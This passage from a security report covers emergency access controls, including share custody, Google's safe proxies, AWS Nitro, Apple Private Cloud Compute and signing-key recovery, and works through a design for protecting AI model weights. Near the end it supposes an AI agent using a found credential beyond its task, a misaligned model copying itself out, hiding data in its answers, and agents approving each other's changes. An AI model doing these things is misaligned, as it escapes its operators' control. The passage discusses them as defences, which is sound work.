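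Tarn can turn this into limits on where holders live and work. For secrecy, at most k − 1 holders should share a team, building or country. For availability, no single disaster should be able to remove more than n − k. With three of five, both limits are two. With five of seven, up to four holders could share an employer without giving it the secret, but only two could live in the same flood plain. IANA's rule about separate organisations addresses the first limit, but it doesn't protect against a government with power over several of those organisations.

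An intruder could also collect shares over several years. If the 5% is a yearly risk, each holder has about a 14% chance of having lost a share after three years, and the chance that a thief has collected three of the five is 2.3%. IANA's annual inventory would not reveal this, because a holder whose share somebody has copied can still prove that he has it. Tarn could issue fresh shares of the same secret every year, drawn from a new random curve with the same starting point. Shares from different years cannot be combined, so the thief would have to reach three holders within one year. This lowers the three-year risk to about 0.35%. The holders must destroy their old shares each time, since any three from the same year could still be used to reconstruct the secret.

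## Platforms that restrict or remove emergency login: Google, AWS Nitro and Apple Private Cloud Compute

Sealed keys and shared custody control who can use an emergency login, but the login still exists. Google has restricted emergency logins so much that its engineers rarely enter a running system and almost never do so alone. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says that nobody can log in to the machines that host its customers' servers, and Apple says something similar about some of the servers that handle AI requests from its phones and computers. These descriptions come mostly from the companies themselves, and outsiders have checked some more thoroughly than others.

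### A second person and a limited set of commands

Engineers usually administer a server by opening a shell on it, a session in which they type commands and the machine runs them. Anyone who steals an engineer's credentials can do the same. Google first tried recording every shell session centrally and searching the commands for suspicious behaviour, but such alerts come only after the commands have run, and a skilled intruder can disguise what he types.

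Google has since replaced most shells with programs called safe proxies, which the book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail. For example, an engineer who needs to stop a misbehaving program sends the request to the proxy, which logs it and checks that she belongs to the administrators' group. Because stopping a program is risky, the proxy waits for approval from someone in a second group before it runs the command and returns the result. The servers refuse direct connections except in an emergency.

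The second approval also catches mistakes, such as a command that names every server instead of one. Google's wider project requires every change to go through automation, pre-checked software or an audited emergency route. Google estimates that the project could have prevented about 13% of the outages the company evaluated, or made them less severe. Google hasn't published the calculation, but the figure suggests that restricting logins can improve reliability as well as security.

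Dual authorization works only if the second person feels able to refuse. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of the book by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, gives the example of an engineer who approves a suspicious request because a manager is standing over her desk. It suggests letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards. Both people also probably use the same kind of company computer, so an intruder who can take over one can often take over the other. Google therefore makes the requester confirm risky operations on a specially secured phone as well. A dishonest engineer would confirm her own request on the phone, so Google still requires the second person's approval.

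### Google's remaining emergency login

The proxy and its rules can fail too. A bad update to the authorization system might block thousands of legitimate requests, including the ones needed to repair it. Google therefore has a break-glass mechanism that bypasses the authorization system completely. Barrett and colleagues recommend monitoring every use of it, testing it regularly and restricting it to the engineers responsible for keeping services running.

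Google normally gives a computer no extra trust for being on the office network. When the system that checks people and devices has failed, engineers can get in only from "panic rooms", which have additional physical security. The chapter notes the irony of falling back on location, which the normal system does not trust.

Google usually has each team review its own use of emergency access. A team might go through the previous week's uses at its weekly meeting, where colleagues who know the work can tell when someone keeps opening a resource they don't need. A central group at Google looks for outside intruders, because an intruder may take one small step in each of several teams' systems.

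By June 2024, Google had stricter rules for what it calls foundational services, such as critical identity systems. An engineer needs a colleague's approval even in an emergency, and must cite that emergency. Access typically lasts less than a day, and a security team audits every grant.

The one exception is when Google has locked itself out. An engineer can then open a shell alone, using keys that Google keeps offline on tamper-resistant hardware. Google creates these keys through a separate audited process and records the whole session. The keys are a break-glass credential much like Tarn's security key in the safe, and Google, one of the world's largest operators of computers, has not found a way to do without them. Google does not disclose how many people can reach the hardware or how many must be present.

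Engineers seldom need that login because the system makes most repairs itself. Each machine compares its files with a central list of what it should contain, and the system repairs any difference, whether a disk fault or an intruder caused it. If an update fails and the machine can't return to its previous state, Google reinstalls it or replaces the hardware, according to *Design for Recovery*, by Joyner, McCune and colleagues. An intruder who has stolen one engineer's credentials can run only the commands that the proxy allows, and the system will probably undo any change the intruder makes to a machine's files.

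### Nitro, a host without a login

AWS rents out virtual servers under the name EC2, and one physical machine, called the host, can run several of them. Nitro combines AWS's own hardware cards, a security chip and a small hypervisor, the software that divides a host into virtual servers. AWS says that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host, read the memory of a customer's server, or read customer data on encrypted storage.

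Operators still have to maintain the hosts, so AWS gives them a limited set of administrative commands. The host checks the operator's identity and permissions, AWS logs the request, and none of the commands returns customer data. Nitro's components never start outbound connections. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that a single hardened service listens for commands and answers them.

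A thief with an operator's credentials might disrupt a customer's server, but he would have no command for copying its contents. The credentials are tokens that expire quickly and work only for particular machines, and quotas limit how many machines he could affect. AWS designed the system so that malicious use of these commands would do about as much damage as a minor hardware fault, which well-run customers must already be able to survive.

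This restriction makes subtle faults harder for AWS to diagnose. Its staff cannot examine the faulty host while it is running, so they work with the customer, at the customer's request, to reproduce the problem on separate test hardware. A fault that appears only under one customer's real workload could be very hard to reproduce. AWS accepts this drawback and says it must therefore test more thoroughly before release.

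Nitro protects customers from AWS's staff but not from their own staff. If Tarn moved its ordering system to EC2, a thief who took over Tarn's emergency account there would have all the rights of Tarn's administrators. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes how a customer can build a machine image (the template from which a server starts) that shuts out its own operators too. If Tarn used such an image, its two IT staff would have the same difficulty diagnosing faults that AWS has.

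### What NCC Group checked

AWS hired the security company NCC Group in late 2022 to assess its claims about Nitro. *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023) is the German version of NCC Group's report. The reviewers interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the lead developer, and used an AWS system to read internal design documents, without taking copies.

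| Examined | Left out |
|---|---|
| The administrative commands, and how AWS develops and releases them | Detailed review of how AWS built particular components, and any hands-on testing |
| What administrators, developers and their managers can do | The hypervisor, the firmware and the Nitro cards |
| Whether the design contains or needs another way in | Physical security |

They assessed seven claims, including that staff cannot log in to a host and that a host runs only tested, signed software. They concluded that the design fully supports all seven, and found no special route for emergency access. They judged each claim by whether the design failed to meet it, and do not guarantee that AWS built what its documents describe.

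The review is good evidence that AWS did not plan a hidden login and that its engineers could explain the system consistently to experienced outsiders. It is weak evidence against a programming error in the hypervisor or an undocumented way in, because the reviewers saw what AWS chose to show them. It also describes the system only as of early 2023. AWS (2026) has since said that its service terms include the restrictions on operators, which gives customers a contract but no way to inspect a host.

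### Private Cloud Compute and public software

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for the user's device. Its published design bans privileged runtime access, meaning any interface that would let Apple's staff bypass the privacy protections on a running server, even during a serious outage.

Apple gives outsiders more to check than AWS does, because it publishes the software images that its production servers run. Researchers can search an image for a login that shouldn't be there. Apple could still publish one image and run another, so the user's device also checks the server. Each server uses keys protected by its hardware to report a fingerprint of its software, a short number calculated from the whole image that changes if any line of the software changes. The device encrypts its request only for servers whose fingerprint appears in a public log.

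An intruder who wanted to read requests with altered software would have to get it signed and then listed where researchers could find it. The attack might still succeed if nobody examined the image closely, or if the intruder could make the hardware report a false fingerprint. Apple also makes both the server and the device that checks it, so users still have to trust Apple's hardware.

Because the servers are not supposed to keep a request after answering it, operators can erase and restart a faulty server without losing anyone's data. If the software is at fault, Apple has to release a corrected image and list it publicly, since no engineer can log in and patch the machine.

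### Whoever signs the software has the emergency power

All three designs depend on controlling which software a machine will run. If a Nitro host accepts only software that AWS has signed, someone who got their own program signed would not need a login, because the program could create one or copy the data. The emergency power therefore moves from the administrator's account to the release process and its signing keys.

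Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the controls on that process as of May 2024. Borg is the system that runs programs across Google's data centres. By default, an engineer other than the author must review each change. An isolated system then builds the program and signs a certificate recording the source code used. Borg will not start a program without a suitable certificate.

This process has its own break-glass route, an emergency flag that lets a developer run unreviewed code during an outage. She must give a reason, and Google keeps a snapshot of the code and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. The flag also lets engineers work when the checking system breaks, which avoids a circular dependency like the ones at Facebook and Cloudflare. Google's description of the flag does not include a second approver. Its stricter rule for foundational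 services suggests that one person cannot use the flag alone there, but other services may rely on those notifications to catch misuse.

Google also admits that review before release doesn't suit some work, including machine-learning code that engineers change constantly as they experiment. It uses other controls for that code but doesn't describe them. AI laboratories do a lot of this work, often on the machines that hold their models.

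The signing key is an obvious target. Build systems often run scripts written by ordinary programmers, and a malicious script could copy a key stored on the same machine. *Deploying Code*, by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues, recommends running the scripts in a separate environment with no access to the key. Review by one colleague still fails if that colleague is an accomplice, or if an intruder controls both the programmer's and the reviewer's accounts. *Deploying Code* also recommends that every emergency release raise an alarm and be audited quickly.

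Joyner and colleagues advise using the ordinary release system, run at full speed, for emergencies, because staff then use it every week and know that it works. The ability to change the speed becomes a privilege in its own right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has 10,000 servers and normally updates 100 on the first day. An intruder who can sign software but can't change the pace reaches 1% of the servers that day, which gives engineers time to notice. If he controls the pace as well, he might reach all 10,000 within an hour. Barrett and colleagues describe a separate rate limiter that must approve each change before a server accepts it, so that taking over the release system is not enough. The limiter protects availability better than secrecy, because if all the servers hold the same secret, such as a copy of a model's weights, the intruder needs to reach only one of them.

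### Recovering from a stolen signing key

An intruder who controls signing for one day can do damage that outlasts his access. Joyner and colleagues show how this could happen through a feature meant to keep intruders out. Suppose release 7 of a program has a security flaw that release 8 fixes. The company wants to be able to go back to release 7 if release 8 crashes, but once release 8 has proved reliable, nobody should be able to reinstall release 7.

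Each release therefore carries a security number and a minimum. Release 8 raises the security number from 3 to 4 and leaves the minimum at 3, so a server can still go back to release 7. Release 9 raises the minimum to 4, and any server that has run it will no longer run release 7, even though the company's signature on release 7 is genuine.

If the intruder signs a release whose minimum is the largest number the system can store, the servers will reject any later release that doesn't carry the same number, so the numbers can no longer separate safe releases from unsafe ones. To recover, the company has to start signing with a new key, stop trusting the old one, and include code that recognises that minimum and resets it. It should then quickly withdraw the release containing the reset code, which would help anyone else trying to bring back an old flaw.

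A server accepts signatures made with the new key only if it already has the matching public key. Srinivasan (2026), a Google engineer, uses the term "rotation gap" for the time it takes to distribute that public key to thousands of machines. The gap lasted 21 months for the DNS root key. The company could announce the new key in a release signed with the old one, but the thief also has the old key and can send the servers his own signed release.

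It is safer to install the public half of a spare key on every server in advance and keep the private half offline. The spare key is then the release system's equivalent of a break-glass account and needs the same precautions, including tests, storage at two sites and an alarm on any use. It also justifies a stricter quorum than Tarn needs for its safes, because one signature can change every server the company owns.

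### Costs, and faults that software cannot repair

Proxies need maintenance, spare copies and access rules. A mistake in the rules can lock out authorized people or let in people who should not have access, and an intruder who takes over a proxy gains a valuable position. Google found it expensive even to give some staff a second, more secure computer, and people had little incentive to maintain the extra equipment once managers had moved on to other priorities.

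Requiring two people to agree locks out a small company more often than a large one. If Ines and Tomasz each have a 20% chance of being unreachable, as before, needing both of them would lock Tarn out in 36% of emergencies, up from 4%. Tarn could add approvers from outside IT, as it does for its safes, but the finance director cannot judge whether a command is dangerous. Tarn is better off renting these protections from a cloud company and concentrating on its own administrators' accounts.

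Even Google can't fix some faults with software. A machine that can't start far enough to check a signature can't install a signed repair. A damaged or malicious component that handles its own updates may reject a good version. Some devices store the keys they trust in write-once memory, so they can change keys only a few times, and any error is permanent. Spare parts cause a similar problem, because a circuit board stored for four years may trust only a key that the company has since retired. Joyner and colleagues suggest signing each release with both the old and the new key, or updating old parts through intermediate releases one at a time.

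Otherwise, somebody has to replace the hardware by hand. A cloud company with spare machines in every building can do this routinely for one server. If a faulty release disables all its servers at once, it may not have enough spares, and its engineers will need physical access to the buildings, as Facebook's did in 2021. Releasing in stages reduces that risk. Google also reduces it by putting self-contained copies of its critical services on equipment racks in different regions, so that engineers who can reach one rack can repair it and restore other systems from there.

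## Emergency access to systems that hold model weights: a worked design

AWS gives its staff no command for reading a customer's memory on a Nitro host, and an AI laboratory could restrict the servers that run its models in the same way. It would still need a plan for when those servers fail or nobody can sign in. Tarn can tolerate an emergency account that opens everything because it can change its passwords after a theft and carry on, but a laboratory cannot take back a stolen model. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model, and might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

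### What RAND and the SL5 draft require

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and used their answers to define five security levels. Each level includes the measures of those below it. RAND offers the levels as a benchmark for planning, not a standard that a company can formally meet.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | A requirement that affects emergencies |
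|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The laboratory logs access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Staff confirm sensitive actions with a security key |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two people approve changes to sensitive code, and nobody can force a change through |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours |
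| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody can recover a lost key |

From SL3 upwards, staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult. Each full copy, for instance to set up a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND suggests that at most 20 people should be able to make such copies, and at most 50 should have direct access on an isolated network. Some of the experts thought that weights could not be secure unless the laboratory limited access to a few dozen people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

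In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025, wants AI laboratories to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft, describes a network with no outside connections. The network contains weight enclaves, which are isolated zones where computers use the weights and from which little data can leave.

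The draft requires two authorised people to approve operations on the weights or on the keys that protect them (dual authorisation). At least one of the two must be a specially vetted custodian. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. OpenAI's security chief, a deputy security chief at Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed to the draft, though they may not endorse all of it.

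Anthropic uses two of these measures. When it activated its stricter ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 controls. It had also begun to limit the bandwidth out of the environments that hold the weights. Anthropic designed these protections against attackers who do not work for a state, and its policy at the time also put insiders recruited by a state out of scope. Its use of these measures therefore does not imply that they would stop the intruders described in the earlier sections.

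### Emergencies in the two texts

RAND names break-glass access as a danger. Experts told it that a few people in operations or legal work may be able to reach every encryption key, even in organisations with several layers of encryption and access control. RAND worries about this access because it bypasses the other defences and because some of the departments that hold it know little about technology. It also describes intruders who break an important service, expecting staff to connect a debugging device to an isolated network as they hurry to repair the service.

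RAND's SL5 allows no emergency exceptions. If staff lose a key, they lose the data it protects, and the security rules still apply while the system is down.

The SL5 draft contains no rule on emergency access. Thiergart and colleagues come closest when they reproduce advice from NIST, the American standards agency, to weigh the risks of dual authorization where public safety requires an immediate response. They also list as an open question how to provide spares for encryption devices that block all traffic when they fail. Emergency access may fall outside the draft's present scope, because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves the rest to existing government frameworks. But its security objectives include availability, and a laboratory that built an enclave from the draft today would have to work out its own way of repairing it.

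### Does any emergency require a readable copy?

Calder is an imaginary AI laboratory with 600 staff and one valuable model, whose weights take up 2 TB. Calder keeps the weights encrypted in storage, and servers in its enclave decrypt them only in memory. Calder can face four kinds of emergency: identity lockout, service failure, active intrusion and lost decryption keys. None of these should normally require anyone to make a readable copy, meaning one that works without Calder's keys.

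An identity lockout is the easiest case to check. If a faulty Conditional Access policy shuts out every administrator, Calder needs to repair the policy, which does not require access to the weights. The model keeps running because its servers do not sign in as people.

When the service itself fails, staff may want to restart servers, return to an earlier release or move the work to another site. Engineers can do all of this without reading the weights, because only the servers need to read them. A harder case is a model that starts giving nonsensical answers, possibly because the stored weights are damaged. Marit, the engineer on call, can check this without seeing the weights by running a program inside the enclave that calculates a fingerprint of each file and compares it with the recorded one. If they differ, the servers reload the file from an encrypted backup. If they match, the fault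 is elsewhere.

During an intrusion, another copy of the weights would only give the intruder another target. Investigators often copy a server's memory to look for malicious programs, but at Calder that memory contains readable weights, so they should analyse it inside the enclave, with tools that Calder approved beforehand, and take out only their findings. This is slower than sending the memory to an outside specialist, and the specialist may have to travel.

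If Calder loses its decryption keys, custodians can rebuild them from shares inside a new hardware security module, as IANA can for the DNS root key. If too many shares are also missing, nobody can make a readable copy of the weights, and Calder has to train the model again.

The claim fails in one case, if researchers find a flaw in the security hardware of Calder's AI chips and the manufacturer withdraws its guarantee for all of them. No server would then meet Calder's conditions for receiving the weights. Calder could shut the model down until the manufacturer repairs the chips, perhaps for weeks, or run it on servers that an administrator could read. Buying chips from two manufacturers would reduce this risk. A laboratory that cannot afford to do so should decide in advance whether it would shut the model down or use the less secure servers, because during an outage most of the pressure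 will be to resume service.

### Keeping sign-in separate from decryption

Calder starts with two emergency accounts for its Entra ID tenant, set up as Microsoft advises. They can repair sign-in rules and restore other administrators, but they must not be able to decrypt the weights. If Calder kept its decryption keys in an Azure service under the same tenant, anyone who stole an emergency account's security key could reach the decryption keys, because the emergency accounts are Global Administrators and can claim rights over the company's Azure subscriptions.

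Calder therefore keeps the decryption keys in its own hardware security modules at two sites. The modules don't accept Entra ID sign-ins. They have their own list of authorised people, who identify themselves with smartcards. The modules also have to work when Entra ID, Calder's DNS and the office network are all down, so the servers reach them over a dedicated connection at a fixed address.

One key encrypts the weights. The module encrypts that key with a master key, which leaves the module only as an encrypted backup that the custodians can open. When a server starts, its AI chip sends the module a signed report containing a fingerprint of the software it is running, much as Apple's servers do for a user's phone. If the fingerprint is on a list of approved software, the module sends the weights key in a form that only that chip can open. No person takes part, so a server can restart at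 night without waking anyone.

RAND's benchmark for SL4 is stricter because it requires the protected part of the chip to generate the key itself and never release it. Calder's arrangement lets many servers use one encrypted copy, but a flaw in the module could expose the key they all share.

The approved list needs the same protection as the keys, because anyone who can add a program to it can have the weights sent to that program. If reviewers approved code with their ordinary work accounts, an intruder with Global Administrator rights could take over two of those accounts and approve his own program, so the separate key system would add little protection against him. At Calder, reviewers therefore sign enclave software with their smartcards, and the module checks the signatures itself.

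### Who can do what in an emergency

The modules and the enclave accept only the actions in this table. Calder chose the actions and the number of people each one requires when there was no emergency.

| Action | Who must approve it | What can leave the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model or disconnect the enclave | Any one of the on-call staff | Nothing |
| Restart servers on the current release | One on-call engineer | Status messages |
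| Return to the previous approved release | One on-call engineer | Status messages |
| Run a diagnostic program approved in advance | Two engineers | A report of up to 10 MB |
| Start the model at the second site | Two engineers | Nothing, because an encrypted copy is already there |
| Approve new software | Two reviewers and three of five custodians, after 24 hours | Nothing |
| Rebuild the master key in a new module | Five of seven share-holders, meeting in person | Nothing |

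Nobody can open a shell, export a key, copy readable weights, switch off logging or raise the limit on outgoing data. The system does not include these actions, so even a larger group cannot approve them. This matters if an intruder has deceived or threatened the whole group.

Stopping the model needs only one person, because Calder can reverse the outage if the stop was wrong. This also suits an emergency in which the model itself is doing harm. An employee could stop the service out of spite, but the log would identify her card, and Calder could restart the servers within minutes.

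The custodians approve requests at a dedicated workstation in a locked room at each site. The workstation has no internet connection or email, and two people must be present. Malicious software on it could still display one request and submit another, so each custodian uses a card reader with its own small screen, which shows the action and the fingerprint of the software before she enters her PIN.

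The module discards any approval that isn't used within an hour, so an intruder cannot collect old approvals for later. Servers request a renewal of the weights key every six hours, and approved software erases the key and the weights from a server's memory if 12 hours pass without a renewal. If both modules fail, every server can therefore keep running for at least six more hours. A limit shorter than 12 hours would cut off a stolen server sooner but give the staff less time to repair a module.

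Calder cannot make the Global Administrator role expire in the same way, because Microsoft's design requires it to be permanently active. After anyone uses an emergency account, the monitoring firm phones every two hours until a second person confirms that the session has ended.

### The alarm and the work afterwards

Any use of an emergency account, and any action in the table beyond an ordinary restart, alerts the outside monitoring firm and someone who holds no card, such as a member of Calder's board. The modules send their logs through a one-way connection, whose hardware cannot carry data back. RAND recommends such connections at SL4 so that an intruder who reaches the logging system cannot edit its records from the other side. If the one-way connection breaks, the enclave still accepts a stop or a restart, but staff must telephone the firm before the module accepts anything else.

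When the emergency is over, Calder disables the emergency account it used until staff have checked and resealed its security key. The second account stays ready. Calder also reinstalls the workstation and replaces any card that left its holder's sight. After an intrusion, the enclave re-encrypts the weights under a new key. At 1 GB per second this takes about 33 minutes, and no person handles the data. Re-encryption doesn't help if the intruder already has both an encrypted copy and the old key.

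Within three days, someone who took no part in the repair compares the module's log, the monitoring firm's copy and the notes the second person took in the room. An action that appears in only one of these records counts as a possible break-in. The reviewer also asks why the ordinary tools were not enough.

### Why the limit on outgoing data has to stay on

One of RAND's main defences relies on the size of the weights, because a thief who can take data out only slowly needs a long time to copy Calder's 2 TB. But he may not need all of it. RAND warns that a copy with each weight rounded to 4 bits can still perform well, and that even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. If Calder stores its weights at 16 bits each, a quarter of them at 4 bits comes to 125 GB.

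| Outgoing speed | Time to copy 2 TB | Time to copy 125 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GB per second | 200 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
| 100 MB per second | 5.6 hours | 21 minutes |
| 500 KB per second | 46 days | 2.9 days |
| 3.2 KB per second | 20 years | 15 months |

The last row is RAND's suggestion for SL4, a yearly total of 5% of the size of the weights. RAND advises assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the stored size, which would tighten the limit further.

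A laboratory that sells access to its model cannot work within that limit. If Calder sends customers ten million 2 KB answers a day, 20 GB leaves the enclave daily, or 7.3 TB a year, more than three times the size of the model. A limit of 500 KB per second would leave room for busy hours. Theft would then take days or weeks, so the defence depends on somebody noticing in time. RAND's experts disagreed about output limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The SL5 draft avoids much of the difficulty by focusing on models that a laboratory uses internally for research, where software in the enclave can discard most of the text before anything leaves.

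Even the looser limit leaves time to respond to an alarm. Tarn needed 40 minutes to recognise a break-in on a weekday afternoon. In that time, at 500 KB per second, an intruder could take 1.2 GB, less than a thousandth of the model. At 10 GB per second, the intruder could take 24 TB, enough for twelve complete copies. If nobody read the alert until Monday morning, the intruder could take about 54 GB under the limit, less than half of the 125 GB.

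Staff are most likely to ask for an exception during an emergency. Marit might want the limit raised to 100 MB per second for an hour so that she can send files to a supplier, and in that hour 360 GB could leave. Calder can avoid most of these requests by preparing for them. It keeps an encrypted copy at the second site so that it doesn't have to send one during an outage. Its diagnostic programs summarise logs inside the enclave. The limit applies only to outgoing data, so replacement software and data can come in at full speed. Calder sets the limit in hardware, as RAND and the SL5 draft both recommend, by using a cable or device that cannot carry more. To raise the limit, somebody would have to enter the building and replace that hardware, which would take too long to be tempting.

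Physical media need equal care. A courier who drives a 2 TB disk for six hours moves data at an average of 93 MB per second, nearly 200 times Calder's limit. Calder encrypts each disk so that only the module at the receiving site can decrypt it, which prevents a thief or a dishonest courier from reading the data.

### An intruder with administrator rights

Suppose an intruder becomes a Global Administrator of Calder's tenant. He can do serious damage to the company by reading mail, locking out the staff and deleting both emergency accounts. But he cannot sign in to the modules, which do not accept the tenant's accounts, or open a shell on the servers, so none of the accounts he controls gives him access to readable weights.

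His best remaining chance is to persuade the people who have cards. He could stop a company service, then use the security chief's real account to ask the custodians to approve an urgent repair. This is the deliberate disruption that RAND describes. The custodians must phone each other on numbers from a printed list and read the card reader's screen. If he fools one engineer into returning to the previous release, Calder loses some new features for a day. If he wants new software approved, he must also get it past two reviewers and keep up the deception for 24 hours while the monitoring firm calls people about it.

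The intruder could instead copy weights stored outside the enclave. RAND warns that laboratories may have copies their security teams do not know about, such as files left over from training or a researcher's temporary copy. Calder's scheme protects only the copies inside the enclave, so staff have to search the rest of the network regularly for others, as RAND requires from SL2 upward.

### A coerced custodian

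A state that threatens one of the five custodians gets one card. That custodian cannot approve anything alone, and if she refuses to come to the workstation, the other four can still act. The quorum helps much less if the state can reach several people. RAND's experts gave leading state hacking groups a 60 to 80% chance of success when they use extortion against an arbitrary target, and the most capable states more than 80%. Those figures apply to a whole organisation, where the attacker can choose the weakest person. But if the chance were 70% for each custodian independently, the attacker would defeat a three-of-five rule 84% of the time.

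Calder therefore gives the quorum no power to release weights. An attacker who coerces three custodians gets help only with approving new software, and still needs both reviewers, a malicious program that looks harmless and 24 hours without an objection. RAND recommends physical protection at SL5 for people who handle sensitive material. Another precaution is a second PIN that appears to work normally but alerts the monitoring firm, although an attacker who has read about such PINs may threaten a custodian against using one.

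RAND points out that a recruiter need not reveal whom he works for. He may tell a custodian that he represents a safety campaign or a newspaper, choosing a cause she supports. She may then cooperate without being threatened, so she would have no reason to use the second PIN. The delay and the review by other people would still work.

The recovery shares are the weak point. Any five of the seven holders could rebuild the master key outside a module by privately combining their shares with the encrypted backup, though they would still need an encrypted copy of the weights. Calder can keep the backup and the shares in separate custody, so that no five holders have both, but it cannot remove the risk as long as the key is recoverable.

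RAND's rule of having no recovery removes it, but Calder may then lose its model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. If several modules at different sites held the master key, and the chance of losing all of them in a year were 0.1%, the average loss for a model that cost $200 million to train would be $200,000 a year. That is a low price for protection against theft if a laboratory expects the strongest states to attack it. A small laboratory that could not afford to train the model twice might reasonably keep the shares.

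### An AI agent that finds a credential

Calder also uses AI agents, programs built on its model that carry out engineering tasks on their own. Suppose an agent is assigned to fix a failed training run. It searches the logs and finds a password that an engineer pasted there during an old outage. The agent might use the password without any hostile intent, because doing so looks like the quickest way to finish the task.

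At Calder, no emergency credential exists as text. The private numbers stay inside security keys, smartcards and modules, and a person has to touch the key or enter a PIN. An agent also can't open a safe to get these devices. The emergency application that AdminDroid recommends for Entra ID would break this rule if Calder kept its certificate as a file, and an agent that found the file could act as an administrator within seconds. The limit on outgoing data and the list of permitted actions matter most here, because they work without a person's response.

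Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider. They expect defences against states to cover much of this threat, and their draft does not yet include measures specific to it. However, when models write experiments in their design, they run them in confined environments outside the weight enclaves, so that a model's own untested code never runs beside the weights.

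The model could also, in principle, hide information in its answers, the one kind of data that has to leave the enclave, but the speed limit would apply to that information too. A more ordinary risk is that agents write and review much of Calder's code. If an agent wrote a change and another instance of the same model approved it, both signatures would reflect the same judgement. Calder therefore issues cards only to people, and an agent may request an emergency action but not approve one. A person may still approve an agent's long and plausible change without understanding it. The best protection against this is to keep the enclave's software small enough that reviewers can read a whole change.

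### What the scheme costs

The table compares the scheme with a laboratory where an engineer can open a shell on any server and the keys are in a file. The times and frequencies are assumptions.

| Emergency | How often | Repair with open access | Repair at Calder | Extra time per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty release, with a good earlier one | 12 times a year | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | None |
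| Identity lockout | Once in 5 years | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| A fault that needs new enclave software | Twice a year | 2 hours | 26 hours | 48 hours |
| Loss of both modules | Once in 20 years | 2 hours | 2 days | 2.3 hours |

Calder would be down for about 50 extra hours a year, or 0.6% of the time, almost all because of the 24-hour wait. If the custodians could approve urgent software in three hours instead, the total would fall to about eight hours, but an attacker might then cause an outage to get software approved quickly. A laboratory that worries mainly about criminals could reasonably accept the faster route, while one that expects state intruders should keep the wait and reduce how often it needs new software, for example by testing each earlier release so that it can return to it. It can also offer customers a smaller, less sensitive model during the wait.

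An outage would also affect Calder's customers. If a hospital relied on the model for urgent decisions, losing it for a day could harm patients. The NIST remark about dual authorization applies to this situation. An exemption from the security rules would be a poor remedy because an intruder could use it too. The hospital needs a second supplier or a procedure that works without the model, just as it needs a backup plan for power cuts.

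Research is harder to fit into the scheme than serving customers. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights, which breaks its SL3 requirements. Researchers would have to rebuild those tools or work in person on an isolated network. If they find this too slow, they will want copies of the weights elsewhere, which the scheme would not protect.

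### Where it fails

The scheme depends on the chips' reports of what they are running. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and that manufacturers of commercial AI chips do not claim to resist physical attacks. An intruder who could forge a chip's report would receive the weights key from the module with no custodian involved. The limit on outgoing data would then be the only remaining safeguard. A faulty module or a malicious manufacturer could have the same effect.

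Two approved programs might each release only harmless output but reveal the weights when run in a particular order thousands of times. A thief would need 12,500 diagnostic reports of 10 MB each to take 125 GB, so Calder can also cap the number of reports per day. The SL5 draft considers having the chip accept only approved sequences of operations, but this technique is still at the research stage.

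The scheme doesn't protect ideas. A model's architecture and training methods are small enough for an engineer to memorize, as RAND acknowledges, so no limit on data will keep them from leaving. The scheme also doesn't stop a competitor from training its own model on millions of Calder's answers.

### How outsiders could check for a hidden route

The SL5 draft lets a laboratory's own chief security officer certify its secure rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. Outsiders have good reason to want stronger assurance, because a laboratory under commercial pressure might describe its published way in truthfully while keeping a second one secret.

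Inspectors could begin with the software. If Calder gave them the source code of every program on the approved list, they could build each one themselves and compare its fingerprint with the one in the module. Calder would have to explain any fingerprint they could not reproduce. It could also publish the fingerprints in a log, as Apple does, so that it could not quietly add a program after the inspectors left. The inspectors would then count the smartcards that each module recognises and ask to see every one.

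Keys are harder to check, because copying a key leaves no trace on the original. Inspectors would have to witness the creation of the master key, as outside auditors do at IANA's key ceremonies. If Calder created its key alone last year, someone might already have a copy, and Calder could fix that only by creating a new key in front of witnesses and re-encrypting the weights.

Inspectors can measure the limit on outgoing data. At 500 KB per second, a 1 GB test file should take 33 minutes to leave the enclave. Inspectors should send files over every connection at once, since separate limits on ten cables would allow ten times the total. To find undeclared connections, they should follow the outer walls of the enclave, where the SL5 draft allows no gaps, and account for everything that passes through them. This works better than checking equipment at random, because if one of 500 racks has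 a hidden cable and inspectors open 20, they have a 4% chance of finding it.

Finally, Calder could hire a team to attack the scheme with the rights of a real administrator. RAND recommends giving such teams employees' credentials, the design and the code, and at SL4 it also recommends running software inside the enclave that keeps trying to contact the outside world. This goes further than NCC Group's review of Nitro, which included no hands-on testing. An attack team can prove that a route exists, but if it finds none, that result applies only to the places it searched on the days it was there. The inspections therefore have to continue for as long as the weights are worth stealing.
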